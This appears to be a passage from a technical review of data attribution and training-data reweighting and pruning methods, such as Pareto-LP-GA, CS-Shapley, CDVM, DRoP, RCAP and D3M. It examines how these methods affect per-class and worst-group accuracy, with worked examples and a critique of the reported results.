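- **Noise.** CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training examples and only ten classes, so errors in the scores will almost always leave some combination that seems to help every class. One could guard against this by choosing the weights with half of the validation set and predicting their effects with the other half.
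- **Large changes.** A Pareto stationary solution is sure to leave no gain for every objective at once only if the objectives are convex, and those of neural networks usually are not. Influence estimates also come with a guarantee of accuracy only for sufficiently small changes to the model, as Koh and colleagues note. A larger edit, or a different network, might still help every class.

At an exact minimum, lowering weights alone can achieve the same first-order predicted effects as both raising and lowering them. Each class's scores sum to zero over the training set, so lowering all weights equally has no predicted effect. Subtracting the largest increase from every weight therefore turns any mix of increases and reductions into reductions alone, without changing the predicted effect.

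### What the first principal component measures

For CIFAR-10, Nahin and colleagues ran a different check based on principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component explained more than 20% of the variance in every case they targeted. They concluded that the vectors did not lie on a hyperplane (the equivalent of a line or plane in higher dimensions) and that a Pareto improvement was possible.

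This number is not enough to answer the question. Ten-entry vectors lie on a hyperplane when the *last* component explains none of the variance. A large first component means that the vectors are close to a single line, and any line lies within a hyperplane. The table compares the share with the true first-order answer for four invented sets of influence vectors.

| Influence vectors for ten classes | Share of first component | Joint gain possible? |
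|---|---|---|
| Multiples of (9, −1, −1, …, −1) | 1.00 | No |
| Multiples of (1, 1, 1, …, 1) | 1.00 | Yes |
| Spread evenly over all vectors whose entries sum to zero | 0.11 | No |
| Spread evenly in all ten dimensions | 0.10 | Yes |

A share above 0.2 rules out the third case, an even spread over a hyperplane, but not the first. The last component alone would not show whether a joint gain is possible either, because the second set lies on a hyperplane and still allows one. The signs of the class weights also matter.

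CIFAR-10 may well have had room for a joint gain, since Nahin and colleagues applied their method partway through training.

### Linear programming

A linear programme is the problem of choosing numbers that maximise or minimise a weighted sum, subject to limits on other weighted sums. The predicted effects of reweighting are weighted sums, so linear programming suits this task.

For example, suppose two examples have vectors (3, −1) and (−1, 2), and we want the largest gain for class A. We give them extra weights w₁ and w₂, each between 0 and 1. The programme maximises the effect on A, 3w₁ − w₂, while keeping the effect on B, −w₁ + 2w₂, above a chosen threshold.

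| Lowest effect allowed on B | w₁ | w₂ | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0 | +3 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | +2.5 | 0 |
| +1 | 1 | 1 | +2 | +1 |

The threshold determines how much of A's gain the programme gives up to protect B. The weights also need limits, because without them, doubling every weight change would double the predicted gains, and the programme would have no best answer.

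Linear programmes tend to produce extreme weights. If the only constraints are one threshold per class and a lower and upper limit on each weight, there is always a best solution in which all but a few weights are at one of their limits, with at most one exception per class. In such a solution for CIFAR-10, at least 49,990 of the 50,000 images would have the lowest or highest weight allowed. If the limits are wide, these are large changes, for which influence estimates are least reliable.

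### How Pareto-LP-GA chooses the weights

Pareto-LP-GA combines a linear programme with a genetic algorithm, which is a search that repeatedly keeps and recombines the best candidates. The user first picks target classes to improve. The programme then looks for example weights with the greatest predicted benefit, subject to a threshold αₖ for each class:

w₁Pₖ(z₁) + … + wₙPₖ(zₙ) ≥ αₖ.

It is hard to know in advance what the thresholds should be. The scores predict loss instead of accuracy, and even when they rank edits well, the sizes they predict can be far off. The genetic algorithm therefore tries many sets of thresholds:

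1. It starts with a population of candidates, each a list of thresholds with one number per class.
2. For each candidate, the linear programme finds a set of example weights.
3. The model trains for one epoch, or pass over the training data, with those weights in the loss.
4. A fitness score rewards higher accuracy on the target classes. If accuracy on another class falls, the score reflects how far it fell.
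5. The algorithm selects the candidates with the best scores, combines parts of them, makes random changes and repeats the process.

At the end, the model trains for its next epoch with the best weights found.

The search tests candidate weights by actual training, so it can reject those whose predicted benefits don't appear. But the fitness score penalises losses in the other classes without forbidding them. A candidate with a small loss in one class and a large gain in another can still get the best score, so the method does not guarantee a Pareto improvement, even on the data it uses for scoring.

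The candidate with the highest fitness score probably scored well partly by chance, so its accuracy on the images used for scoring will overestimate its accuracy on new ones. A fair estimate needs images that were not used in the search.

### One reweighted epoch on CIFAR-10

Nahin and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 because its per-class accuracy shifts a lot between epochs and has room to improve. Their language models for Emotion and AG News passed 90% accuracy on every class within the first epoch, and accuracy on STL-10 also had less room to improve because its images are cleaner.

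The Direct Improvement experiment stopped training ResNet-9 after epoch 10 and targeted two classes with relatively low accuracy, class 0 (aeroplanes) and class 2 (birds). The table shows each class's accuracy before and after one epoch of training on reweighted examples.

| Class | Epoch 10 | Epoch 11, reweighted | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, aeroplane (target) | 0.699 | 0.811 | +11.2 |
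| 1, car | 0.888 | 0.881 | −0.7 |
| 2, bird (target) | 0.667 | 0.743 | +7.6 |
| 3, cat | 0.647 | 0.632 | −1.5 |
| 4, deer | 0.729 | 0.720 | −0.9 |
| 5, dog | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0 |
| 6, frog | 0.802 | 0.845 | +4.3 |
| 7, horse | 0.849 | 0.848 | −0.1 |
| 8, ship | 0.948 | 0.920 | −2.8 |
| 9, truck | 0.817 | 0.818 | +0.1 |
| Average | 0.780 | 0.797 | +1.7 |

Accuracy improved substantially for both target classes and on average, but five of the ten classes got worse. Cats, the weakest class at epoch 10, was not a target, and its accuracy fell further, lowering worst-class accuracy from 0.647 to 0.632.

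Nahin and colleagues describe the losses as minimal. That is fair for horses, where the change is one image in a thousand, but less so for ships. If the accuracies come from CIFAR-10's standard test set, which has 1,000 images per class, the number of misclassified ships rose from 52 to 80, more than the choice of test images would easily explain.

They also tested the method on a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and with TinyViT, a small image transformer. On the ImageNet subset, accuracy rose by 13.7 points for class 10 and fell by 6.5 points for class 4. This trade-off is larger than any on CIFAR-10, and it would not be an improvement for someone who cares about class 4.

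### Comparing with an ordinary epoch

The gains between epochs 10 and 11 combine the effect of the new weights with that of another epoch of training. Separating the two effects requires comparing the reweighted epoch with an ordinary epoch that starts from the same model.

The second CIFAR-10 experiment, which Nahin and colleagues call Course Correction, allows this comparison. Accuracy on classes 5, 7 and 9 fell during epoch 16 of ordinary training, so they went back to epoch 15 and reran epoch 16 with weights chosen to help those classes.

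| Class | Epoch 15 | Epoch 16, ordinary | Epoch 16, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, aeroplane | 0.876 | 0.876 | 0.889 |
| 1, car | 0.866 | 0.868 | 0.870 |
| 2, bird | 0.651 | 0.741 | 0.736 |
| 3, cat | 0.582 | 0.678 | 0.677 |
| 4, deer | 0.729 | 0.783 | 0.785 |
| 5, dog (target) | 0.821 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| 6, frog | 0.859 | 0.859 | 0.855 |
| 7, horse (target) | 0.885 | 0.837 | 0.848 |
| 8, ship | 0.909 | 0.929 | 0.917 |
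| 9, truck (target) | 0.917 | 0.864 | 0.888 |
| Average | 0.810 | 0.822 | 0.826 |

Compared with the ordinary epoch, reweighting raised accuracy on the three target classes by 1.1 to 2.4 points and average accuracy by 0.4 points. Four other classes did worse, and ships again lost the most. Reweighting only reduced the declines in the target classes, although Nahin and colleagues write that it reversed them. All three classes remained below their accuracy at epoch 15. Trucks recovered the most but regained less than half of what they had lost.

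Per-class accuracy is also unstable at this stage of training. In the ordinary epoch, which used no reweighting, accuracy rose 9.6 points for cats and 9.0 for birds, and fell 5.3 for trucks. The average absolute change per class was 4.0 points, compared with 2.9 in the reweighted epoch 11. The 11.2-point gain for aeroplanes is therefore not much larger than an ordinary epoch can produce. Accuracy for aeroplanes may also have been temporarily low at epoch 10, in which case it would probably have recovered without reweighting.

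The Course Correction experiment has a similar problem because its targets were chosen after the results were known. Classes 5, 7 and 9 were targets because they had done badly in one run of epoch 16. If that was partly bad luck, rerunning the epoch with equal weights and a new random order would also tend to raise their accuracy. It would tend to lower accuracy for classes that had been lucky, which might explain some of the loss for ships.

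At epoch 19, the method did not beat ordinary training on every class either. Accuracy on class 5 was 0.795 with the method and 0.810 with ordinary training. Average accuracy over the ten classes was about 0.832 with the method and 0.830 with ordinary training, a difference of roughly 20 images in 10,000. A difference this small could easily come from the random order of the training data.

These comparisons also put ordinary training at a disadvantage because it gets only one attempt, while the genetic algorithm tries many candidates and keeps the best. If 200 ordinary epochs differed only by chance, the best would on average score about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. A fairer comparison would repeat the ordinary epoch as many times as the search trains the model and pick the best by the same fitness score. This would also account for the compute the search uses. With 200 candidates,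 for instance, choosing the weights for a single epoch would take 200 epochs of training, while ordinary training takes 25 epochs in total.

A simple baseline, which gives all images in a target class the same extra weight, tests whether the individual influence scores are needed. If the linear programme's limits allow these weights, it can choose them too, so its *predicted* result is always at least as good as the baseline's. Its actual result is better only if the scores identify the right images within each class. The removal experiments leave this in doubt, because the images that helped a CIFAR-10 class came mainly from that class. Pareto-LP-GA may therefore get much of its effect from giving more weight to the target classes as a whole.

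### Are these Pareto improvements?

Strictly speaking, none of these results is a Pareto improvement. Reweighting lowered accuracy on five CIFAR-10 classes between epochs 10 and 11, on four compared with the ordinary epoch 16, on class 5 compared with the ordinary epoch 19, and on class 4 of the ImageNet subset. The results for epochs 11 and 16 are better described as trade-offs in which the gains were larger than the losses. Such a trade-off may suit a developer who cares most about the target classes and can accept losing a point or two on the others.

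However, the strict standard is very hard to meet with measured accuracies, because they vary by chance. Suppose a change helps two classes and has no real effect on the other eight, but chance makes the measured accuracy of each of the eight equally likely to rise or fall slightly. The probability that none of them falls is 1 in 256, so a single run would nearly always make this Pareto improvement look like a trade-off. Telling the two apart would require repeating both the reweighted and the ordinary training with several random orders, and deciding in advance how small a loss in a class counts as no loss.

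## Scoring and pruning examples: what one number hides about classes

Pareto-LP-GA needs a separate score for every class, but many data attribution methods give each training example only one number, which can hide opposite effects on a class. In *CS-Shapley*, Schoch, Xu and Ji (2022) reduced CIFAR-10 to two classes and measured how a logistic regression model's accuracy changed when they added each of two examples from the same class to its training set. Both examples changed overall accuracy by the same amount, but one raised accuracy on its own class and the other lowered it.

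A score based on overall accuracy is the same for both examples. Schoch and colleagues want the one that harms its own class to score lower, because it may be mislabeled. But such harm doesn't prove that a label is wrong. In the midpoint classifier, the training point at 0 was correctly labeled and still harmed class A.

### How CS-Shapley scores an example

CS-Shapley is a Shapley value, an example's average contribution over many training subsets, with a new measure of performance. Let a_in be the number of correct answers on validation examples from the example's own class, and a_out the number on all other validation examples, each divided by the size of the whole validation set. The two add up to overall accuracy. A training subset then has the value

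v = a_in × e^(a_out).

Going through every subset would take too long, so Schoch and colleagues sample them, one class at a time:

1. They draw a random subset of the training examples from the other classes and hold it fixed.
2. They add the class's own examples one by one in random order, retraining the model and recording how much v changes each time.
3. They repeat this for 500 random subsets and average the changes for each example.
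4. They rescale the class's scores using the in-class accuracy of a model trained on all the data.

They also prove that, if v is an increasing function of a_in times an increasing function of a_out, the formula is almost the only one with two properties they want. First, any accuracy above zero in the example's own class, even with no correct answers elsewhere, must be worth more than perfect accuracy elsewhere with no correct answers in the class. Second, when the in-class validation examples are split into two parts, the values of the parts must add up, and when the other validation examples are split, the weights of the parts must multiply.

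For values to add up, v must be proportional to a_in, and for weights to multiply, v must be exponential in a_out. So v must be a constant times a_in × c^(a_out), for some c greater than 1. The proof doesn't determine c, and Schoch and colleagues choose e. But c determines how much a gain for other classes can make up for a loss in the example's own class, so the theorem doesn't determine that trade-off.

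### Harmful to its own class, but with a positive score

Suppose a model's in-class and out-of-class accuracies are both 0.40, and we add either example P or example Q to its training data.

| Training data | In-class | Out-of-class | Overall | v | Change in v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.597 | |
| With P | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.627 | +0.030 |
| With Q | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.600 | +0.003 |

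CS-Shapley separates the two examples, which overall accuracy does not. But Q still gets a positive contribution, although it harms its own class. For small changes,

change in v ≈ e^(a_out) × (change in a_in + a_in × change in a_out).

A gain in the other class therefore counts a_in times as much as a gain in the example's own class, and here a_in is 0.4. Q loses 0.01 in its own class and gains 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012 from the other, so the sum is slightly positive. The final score averages such changes over many subsets, and in subsets where a_in is close to zero, the other classes hardly count.

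This exchange rate depends on how common the class is, because a_in cannot exceed the class's share of the validation set. With ten equally large classes, the rate is at most 0.1, so it takes at least ten extra correct answers elsewhere to offset one lost in the class. For a class that makes up 90% of the data, the rate can reach 0.9, and CS-Shapley then behaves much like an overall accuracy score.

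An influence vector would record the two effects separately. Suppose another example, R, raises in-class accuracy from 0.40 to 0.402 and leaves out-of-class accuracy unchanged. R also brings v to 0.600, so it gets the same score as Q, even though R is a small Pareto improvement and Q is a trade-off example. With more than two classes, a_out also combines all the other classes, so an example that helps trucks as much as it harms ships leaves it unchanged.

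The sampling procedure already measures accuracy after each added example, so recording the changes by class would give an influence vector without training more models. Shapley values can also target fairness between groups, as in the example weights that Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver (2024) propose in *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by Means of Instance-Level Data Re-weighting*.

### Finding wrong labels and removing valuable examples

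Schoch and colleagues tested CS-Shapley on nine datasets with four types of classifier. They compared it with the ordinary Shapley value, the leave-one-out effect and Beta Shapley, which weights subsets by size.

For the first test, Schoch and colleagues shuffled the labels of a random 20% of the training data and checked examples from the lowest score upwards. They measured success by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every wrong label comes before every correct one. CS-Shapley did best in 15 of 18 cases, which covered nine datasets, each with logistic regression and a support vector machine. The other three cases were on datasets with more than two classes. On handwritten digits with ten classes, CS-Shapley scored 0.877 with logistic regression, while the ordinary Shapley value scored 0.933. They suggest CS-Shapley did worse in these cases because its random subsets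 may contain too few examples from the other classes.

They also removed the highest-scoring examples first, to see how quickly accuracy fell. By a measure that gives early removals more weight, CS-Shapley caused the largest drop in 13 of the same 18 cases and tied for the largest in two.

These results show that the score is useful, but they don't test whether it captures effects on individual classes. The removal test measured overall accuracy, so it cannot show whether high-scoring examples help their own class or how much they harm others. In a replication, Semmler and de Benito Delgado (2024), in *[Re] Classwise-Shapley Values for Data Valuation*, confirmed that CS-Shapley helps to find corrupted labels, but a simpler score called Data Banzhaf did better at finding highly influential examples. Data Banzhaf also averages an example's contribution over subsets, but gives every subset the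 same weight.

### Why the largest clusters can disappear first

Pruning means training on a chosen fraction of the data, usually to save computation. An obvious approach is to remove the examples with the lowest scores. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) explains why this can work poorly with Shapley and Banzhaf values when little data remains.

In one example, eight training points form four clusters of similar points, with 3, 2, 2 and 1 members. A model classifies a cluster's validation points correctly if the training set still has at least one point from that cluster, and wrongly otherwise. Suppose each cluster accounts for a quarter of the validation set, so removing all of a cluster's training points lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points.

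When points join the training set in random order, a point contributes only if it is the first from its cluster. In a cluster of three, this happens one time in three, so each point's Shapley value is 25/3, or about 8.3. For the Banzhaf value, a point contributes only if a random subset contains neither of the other two, which happens one time in four.

| Cluster | Training points | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
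|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Pruning from the lowest value upwards removes all of cluster 1 first, so accuracy falls to 75% with five points left. Keeping one point from each cluster would give 100% with only four. This happens because the values stay fixed while the data change. Once two points of cluster 1 are gone, removing the last one lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points, but its Shapley value is still listed as 8.3. Recomputing the values after every removal would solve the problem here, but would take much more computation.

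The Shapley result depends on the clusters having equal weight in the validation set. If the validation set has the same proportions as the training data, cluster 1 accounts for 37.5 percentage points instead of 25, and every training point has a Shapley value of 12.5, so the order of pruning by Shapley value is arbitrary. Points in the largest cluster still have the lowest Banzhaf value, at 9.4 compared with 12.5 for the other points.

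Brajovic and colleagues saw a similar failure on CIFAR-10, where they estimated Banzhaf values from either 1,000 or 10,000 trained models. Both sets of estimates beat random pruning until about half the data was removed. After that, the estimates from 10,000 models did far worse than random pruning, while those from 1,000 stayed slightly better. More models should make the estimates more accurate, so noise probably doesn't explain the failure.

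### Capping the influence on each validation example

Brajovic and colleagues propose an alternative, Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization (CDVM), which uses a table T with a row for each training example and a column for each validation example. To fill it, they train thousands of models on small random subsets of the training data. The entry Tᵢⱼ is the rate at which models classify validation example j correctly when training example i is in the subset, minus the rate when it isn't. Averaging a row over the validation examples of each class would give that training example's influence vector.

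CDVM chooses a fixed number of training examples to keep. Let vⱼ be the sum of their entries for validation example j. The method maximises

α Σ vⱼ − (1 − α) Σ max(0, vⱼ − κ),

where κ is a cap and α sets the strength of the penalty for exceeding it. With α = ½, this amounts to maximising the sum of min(vⱼ, κ), so influence above the cap earns nothing. In the example with four clusters, a cap equal to the influence of one training point makes the method keep one point from every cluster, because a second point from the same cluster would add nothing. To solve the problem quickly, Brajovic and colleagues let each example be partly selected, then keep those with the largest fractions.

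They tested it on six small datasets, each with 1,000 training examples, and kept between 5% and 30% of the data. The table shows test accuracy with 10% kept, averaged over 25 runs. "Influence optimisation" is an earlier method that uses influence functions to find a set of training examples whose removal changes the model's parameters as little as possible.

| Dataset | CDVM | Influence optimisation | Banzhaf | Random |
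|---|---|---|---|---|
| nomao | 0.830 | 0.858 | 0.710 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.525 | 0.530 | 0.438 | 0.420 |
| pol | 0.757 | 0.472 | 0.607 | 0.710 |
| IMDb | 0.787 | 0.748 | 0.721 | 0.729 |
| adult | 0.703 | 0.648 | 0.628 | 0.673 |
| BBC | 0.941 | 0.938 | 0.905 | 0.901 |

Across the 36 combinations of six datasets and six pruning levels, CDVM performed best in 24 with default settings and in 28 with tuning. Pruning by Banzhaf value did worse than random pruning in 24. Without the cap, CDVM reduces to Banzhaf pruning and its accuracy drops sharply, so the gain comes from the cap.

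With default settings, CDVM failed to beat random pruning on nomao until it had removed 85% of the data. Brajovic and colleagues attribute this to the many near-zero entries of T on that dataset, and they restored CDVM's advantage by training on larger subsets and lowering the cap.

An example's usefulness also depends on how many others remain, which a single score or fixed ranking cannot express. When the best 5%, 10% and 15% of the data were selected separately, each selection worked well only at its own size, and adding or removing a few examples made accuracy collapse.

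CDVM may also protect small classes, since neglecting their validation examples misses possible gains. But it doesn't require every class to benefit, and Brajovic and colleagues report only overall accuracy. The method also adds up entries of T as if examples did not interact, though the researchers acknowledge that they do.

### Pruning by difficulty

Many pruning methods score how hard each example is for a model to learn. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) examined how pruning by such scores affects individual classes. One method, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the examples for which the predicted probability of the correct label varies most during training. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 500 training images each, it had arguably the best average accuracy of the methods tested with one network. But when it kept 10% of the images, it removed some classes entirely. It tended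 to remove the most images from the classes where the model was already least accurate, which the good average concealed.

They explain the conflict between classes with two equally common classes, each a bell curve on a line. The easy class has mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the hard class has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The threshold with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard one. Moving it to −1/3 makes both error rates 9.1%, which raises the average from about 8.5%. As in the midpoint classifier, any shift of the threshold helps one class and harms the other.

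Pruning can produce the threshold at −1/3 if it removes examples at random within each class and leaves half as many from the easy class as from the hard one. Removing the examples nearest to each class's mean also prunes the easy class more, but it barely moves the threshold. In this case, the benefit comes from the number of examples left in each class, and selecting them by distance from the mean undoes it.

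DRoP, the method Vysogorets and colleagues propose, keeps a share of each class in proportion to the class's error rate on a validation set, and picks the images at random. If a model gets 60% of cats right and 90% of ships, DRoP keeps four times as large a share of the cats. After pruning half of CIFAR-100, worst-class accuracy was 45.4%, compared with 35.8% for the full dataset. Average accuracy fell by just under 6 percentage points because the model did worse on other classes.

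A comparison method kept the full dataset and gave more weight in the loss to classes with higher error rates. It raised worst-class accuracy by 5.7 points, less than DRoP's 9.6. Both methods use one number per class and none per example, like the simple baseline for Pareto-LP-GA.

### Choosing a new subset in every epoch

DRoP chooses its subset once, before the final training run. RCAP (Hassan, Khare and Paik, 2026) chooses a new one for every epoch. The number of examples it takes from a class is proportional to the square root of the product of the class's share of the data and its total loss in the previous epoch. If two classes are equally large and one has four times the loss of the other, it gets twice as many examples. Within each class, RCAP is more likely to select examples with a high loss. It caps the losses it uses for this selection so that mislabelled examples, whose loss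 may stay high, don't fill the subset.

Hassan and colleagues compared RCAP with seven other methods on six datasets. The table shows some of their results for ImageNet, where they trained a small network on top of a large pre-trained one. TDDS picks one fixed subset of examples based on how they behave during training.

| Method | Average, half pruned | Worst class, half pruned | Average, 90% pruned | Worst class, 90% pruned |
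|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDDS | 78.8% | 0% | 69.1% | 0% |
| DRoP | 71.8% | 0% | 70.2% | 0% |
| New random subset each epoch | 84.3% | 19.3% | 83.5% | 23.3% |
| RCAP | 84.4% | 24.0% | 83.5% | 26.0% |

With the full dataset, average accuracy was 84.5% and worst-class accuracy 20.7%. A model trained on half the data could be right nearly 79% of the time yet never recognise one of the classes. DRoP's result conflicts with Vysogorets and colleagues' own finding, on a different network, that DRoP improved worst-class accuracy on ImageNet.

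RCAP beats the fixed subsets partly because its subset changes every epoch, so the model trains on more of the data. Random subsets have the same benefit and come close to RCAP on ImageNet. The usual ImageNet validation set has only 50 images per class, so the gap of 2.7 points with 90% of the data pruned amounts to between one and two images.

How many examples pruning keeps from each class matters more when the classes are very unequal in size. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, the largest of 13 classes has 196,613 training images and the smallest has 381. With 90% of the images pruned, worst-class accuracy was 68.5% for RCAP and 0.7% for random subsets drawn without replacement, compared with 69.7% for training on all the images.

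Waterbirds, one of these datasets, shows a Pareto improvement between classes, meaning at least one class gains accuracy and neither loses any. It has only two classes, photographs of land birds and of water birds, so we can calculate the higher class accuracy from the average and the lower one.

| Training on Waterbirds | Lower class accuracy | Average of both | Higher class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
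| Full dataset | 90.3% | 90.9% | 91.5% |
| RCAP, 70% pruned | 92.1% | 92.3% | 92.4% |

The less accurate class with RCAP still scores higher than the more accurate class with the full dataset, so both classes improved. The evidence is modest, because each result averages three runs and a class may have gained as little as about 0.6 points, which is similar to the variation between runs. The ordinary training also gave no extra weight to the smaller class, and adding that weight might have been enough to get the same benefit.

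On CelebA, with half the data pruned, the lower class accuracy rose by 2.2 points and the higher one fell by 0.6. Hassan and colleagues call their measure worst-group accuracy, but their groups appear to be the classes. The results therefore don't show how accuracy changed for blond men or for water birds photographed on land.

### Scoring examples with models that have not seen them

Difficulty scores have another weakness when they come from a model trained on the same examples. A network can fit nearly all its training data, so the scores bunch together. In *UNSEEN*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the model's uncertainty, measured by entropy, was close to zero for over 90% of CIFAR-10 training images. On CIFAR-100, the image rankings from two runs that differed only in their random seed had a correlation of just 0.43.

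The UNSEEN method splits the training data into four parts, trains a model on each part and uses each model to score the images in the other three. The correlation between runs then rises to 0.92. UNSEEN uses these scores to select most of the subset, then trains a new model on the selected images and uses it to pick more from those left out.

| Share pruned | CIFAR-100, entropy | CIFAR-100, UNSEEN | CIFAR-100, random | ImageNet, entropy | ImageNet, UNSEEN | ImageNet, random |
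|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76.7% | 78.6% | 76.0% | 72.7% | 73.6% | 72.2% |
| 50% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 72.4% | 70.9% | 72.1% | 71.1% |
| 70% | 62.5% | 68.5% | 66.3% | 67.6% | 70.3% | 70.0% |

Xu and colleagues also found that when the scores came from models that had not seen the images, most images of the hardest class moved up in the ranking and images of the easiest class moved down. This makes sense because a model is equally sure of the cats and ships it has memorised, but new images of cats are harder to classify than new images of ships. As pruning increased, the variance of accuracy between classes rose rapidly with ordinary entropy scores but stayed lower and more stable with UNSEEN.

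They conclude that reducing the gap between classes improves overall performance. The experiment doesn't establish this, because better scores could have caused both the smaller gap and the higher accuracy. Lower variance doesn't show that the weakest class improved either, since variance also falls when strong classes get worse.

### Overall accuracy against mean per-class accuracy

Overall accuracy and equal treatment of classes conflict most clearly when the test data are unbalanced as well as the training data. *Exploring 3D Dataset Pruning* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studies datasets of three-dimensional objects, where this is common. In ShapeNet55, a collection of 3D models in 55 classes, the largest class has 6,747 training examples and the smallest has 44. In the test set, the largest class is about 140 times the size of the smallest.

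Overall accuracy depends mainly on the large classes, while mean per-class accuracy counts all classes equally. Zhao and colleagues derive how to divide a fixed number of training examples between classes to minimise an error bound. If a class's error falls with the number of its examples m as 1/√m, which is typical of random selection, its share should be proportional to

(difficulty of the class × its weight in the measure)^(2/3).

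Suppose two classes are equally difficult, but one has 140 times as many test examples as the other. The best training subset for overall accuracy then has about 27 times as many examples of the larger class as of the smaller one. The best subset for mean per-class accuracy has equal numbers of each, so no subset is best for both measures.

Both averages can still improve if a class has almost no examples. Under the 1/√m rule, going from one example to four halves a class's error. Taking those three examples from a class with 400 raises that class's error by less than 0.4%. Even if the large class is weighted 140 times as heavily, the small class's gain is roughly 19 times the large class's loss. This is not a Pareto improvement, because the large class gets slightly worse.

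Selecting by difficulty score loses this easy gain because the scores are not comparable between classes. When Zhao and colleagues selected examples by loss, the selection was up to 41 times as unbalanced as it should have been, compared with 1.9 times for a method based on embeddings (the network's internal representations of the objects). The embedding method aims for a subset that covers the whole range of objects. To protect small classes, Zhao and colleagues first fill part of the subset with examples spread across the classes, then choose the rest by coverage.

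The table shows their results on ShapeNet55 using 550 of the 41,952 training examples. EL2N scores an example's difficulty by how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct label.

| Selection method | Overall accuracy | Mean per-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 55.2% | 20.1% |
| EL2N | 52.2% | 19.5% |
| EL2N, balanced across classes | 78.5% | 74.5% |
| DRoP | 45.5% | 54.7% |
| Embedding coverage | 85.5% | 68.4% |
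| Embedding coverage, 40% spread across classes | 85.0% | 74.9% |
| Embedding coverage, 60% spread across classes | 84.3% | 76.5% |

All these models also learned from a teacher network trained on the full dataset, so the accuracies overstate what 550 examples could achieve alone.

Spreading 40% of the budget across classes raised mean per-class accuracy by 6.5 points and lowered overall accuracy by 0.6 points. The same setting raised both measures in five of nine cases (three datasets at three sizes each), and in the other four overall accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points. Zhao and colleagues find that spreading the first 20% or so lowers overall accuracy little, if at all, but that further balancing generally lowers it. DRoP did badly in this setting, which they attribute to unreliable estimates of class difficulty.

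### Balanced classes, unequal groups

Keeping enough examples of each class doesn't protect groups within a class. In Waterbirds, 95% of the water birds in the training data appear against water and 95% of the land birds against land, so a model can do well on average by using the background. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) pruned this and nine similar datasets with five scores and several selection rules. They balanced the classes as far as the data allowed, so that any remaining differences would come from the groups.

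Scores computed by training a model often pick out the rare combinations, such as water birds on land. Ranking the Waterbirds images by how often a network learns and then forgets them finds the rare combinations with an average precision of 23.9%, compared with 4.7% for a random order. Keeping the easiest images therefore risks removing the birds on unusual backgrounds. Scores based on distances between embeddings carried little information about the groups in the more realistic datasets, so they were less likely to make the imbalance worse.

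Keeping the hardest images could make the selected data less biased, but did not reliably raise worst-group accuracy. Models trained on different subsets, each with 10% of the Waterbirds images, could have similar average accuracy but very different worst-group accuracy.

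## CelebA and ImageNet: removing the images that harm the worst-served group

A model that recognises water birds by the water behind them has learned a spurious correlation, which is a link between a label and another feature that holds in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. It does well on most examples but badly on those that break the pattern. Besides backgrounds, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists rare words in text and rules of thumb in medical data as features that models misuse in this way, and notes that models can also misuse gender and race.

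In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) use data attribution to find the training examples that most reduce accuracy on the worst-served groups, and then delete them.

### Guessing age from gender

Jain and colleagues' main example is CelebA-Age, in which a network classifies photographs of celebrities as young or old. They picked the training images so that about 40,000 show young women or old men and about 10,000 show young men or old women. Labeling every woman young and every man old would be right for 80% of these images but wrong for every old woman and young man.

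The images also show wrinkles and grey hair, so the network doesn't follow this rule completely. But after ordinary training, its accuracy was 56.7% on the worst of the four groups and averaged 78.0% over all four.

Group labels for a whole training set are expensive to collect. D3M therefore needs them only for the validation set, which is much smaller. It has four steps:

1. Estimate each training image's effect on each validation image.
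2. Average these effects within each group, which gives every training image an influence vector with one entry per group.
3. Combine the entries into a single score, with more weight on groups where the model has a high loss.
4. Remove the training images with negative scores and retrain the model.

### How TRAK scores a training image

For the first step, Jain and colleagues use the method from *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), which computes a datamodel with less compute. A datamodel predicts a model's output by adding up one score per training example.

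TRAK measures the model's output on an example by f = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. This is zero at p = ½ and rises as the model becomes more confident in the correct label. TRAK then treats f as a linear function of the network's parameters, so the network behaves like a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients of f. Statisticians have long had a good formula for leave-one-out effects in logistic regression.

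The gradients have one entry per parameter, so they are too long to work with. TRAK multiplies each one by a table of random numbers, which turns it into a much shorter list g but roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. The score of training example i for validation example v is then

τᵢ(v) = g(v)ᵀ (Σ g(zⱼ) g(zⱼ)ᵀ)⁻¹ g(zᵢ) × (1 − pᵢ),

where the sum runs over the training set and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of training example i. As in the influence function, there is a gradient for the validation example, an inverse curvature and a gradient for the training example.

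To reduce the effect of randomness in training, Park and colleagues average over models trained on random subsets of the data. They also shrink every score towards zero and set the smallest ones to exactly zero. Jain and colleagues used 100 models, each trained on half of the data, which takes as much compute as 50 full training runs.

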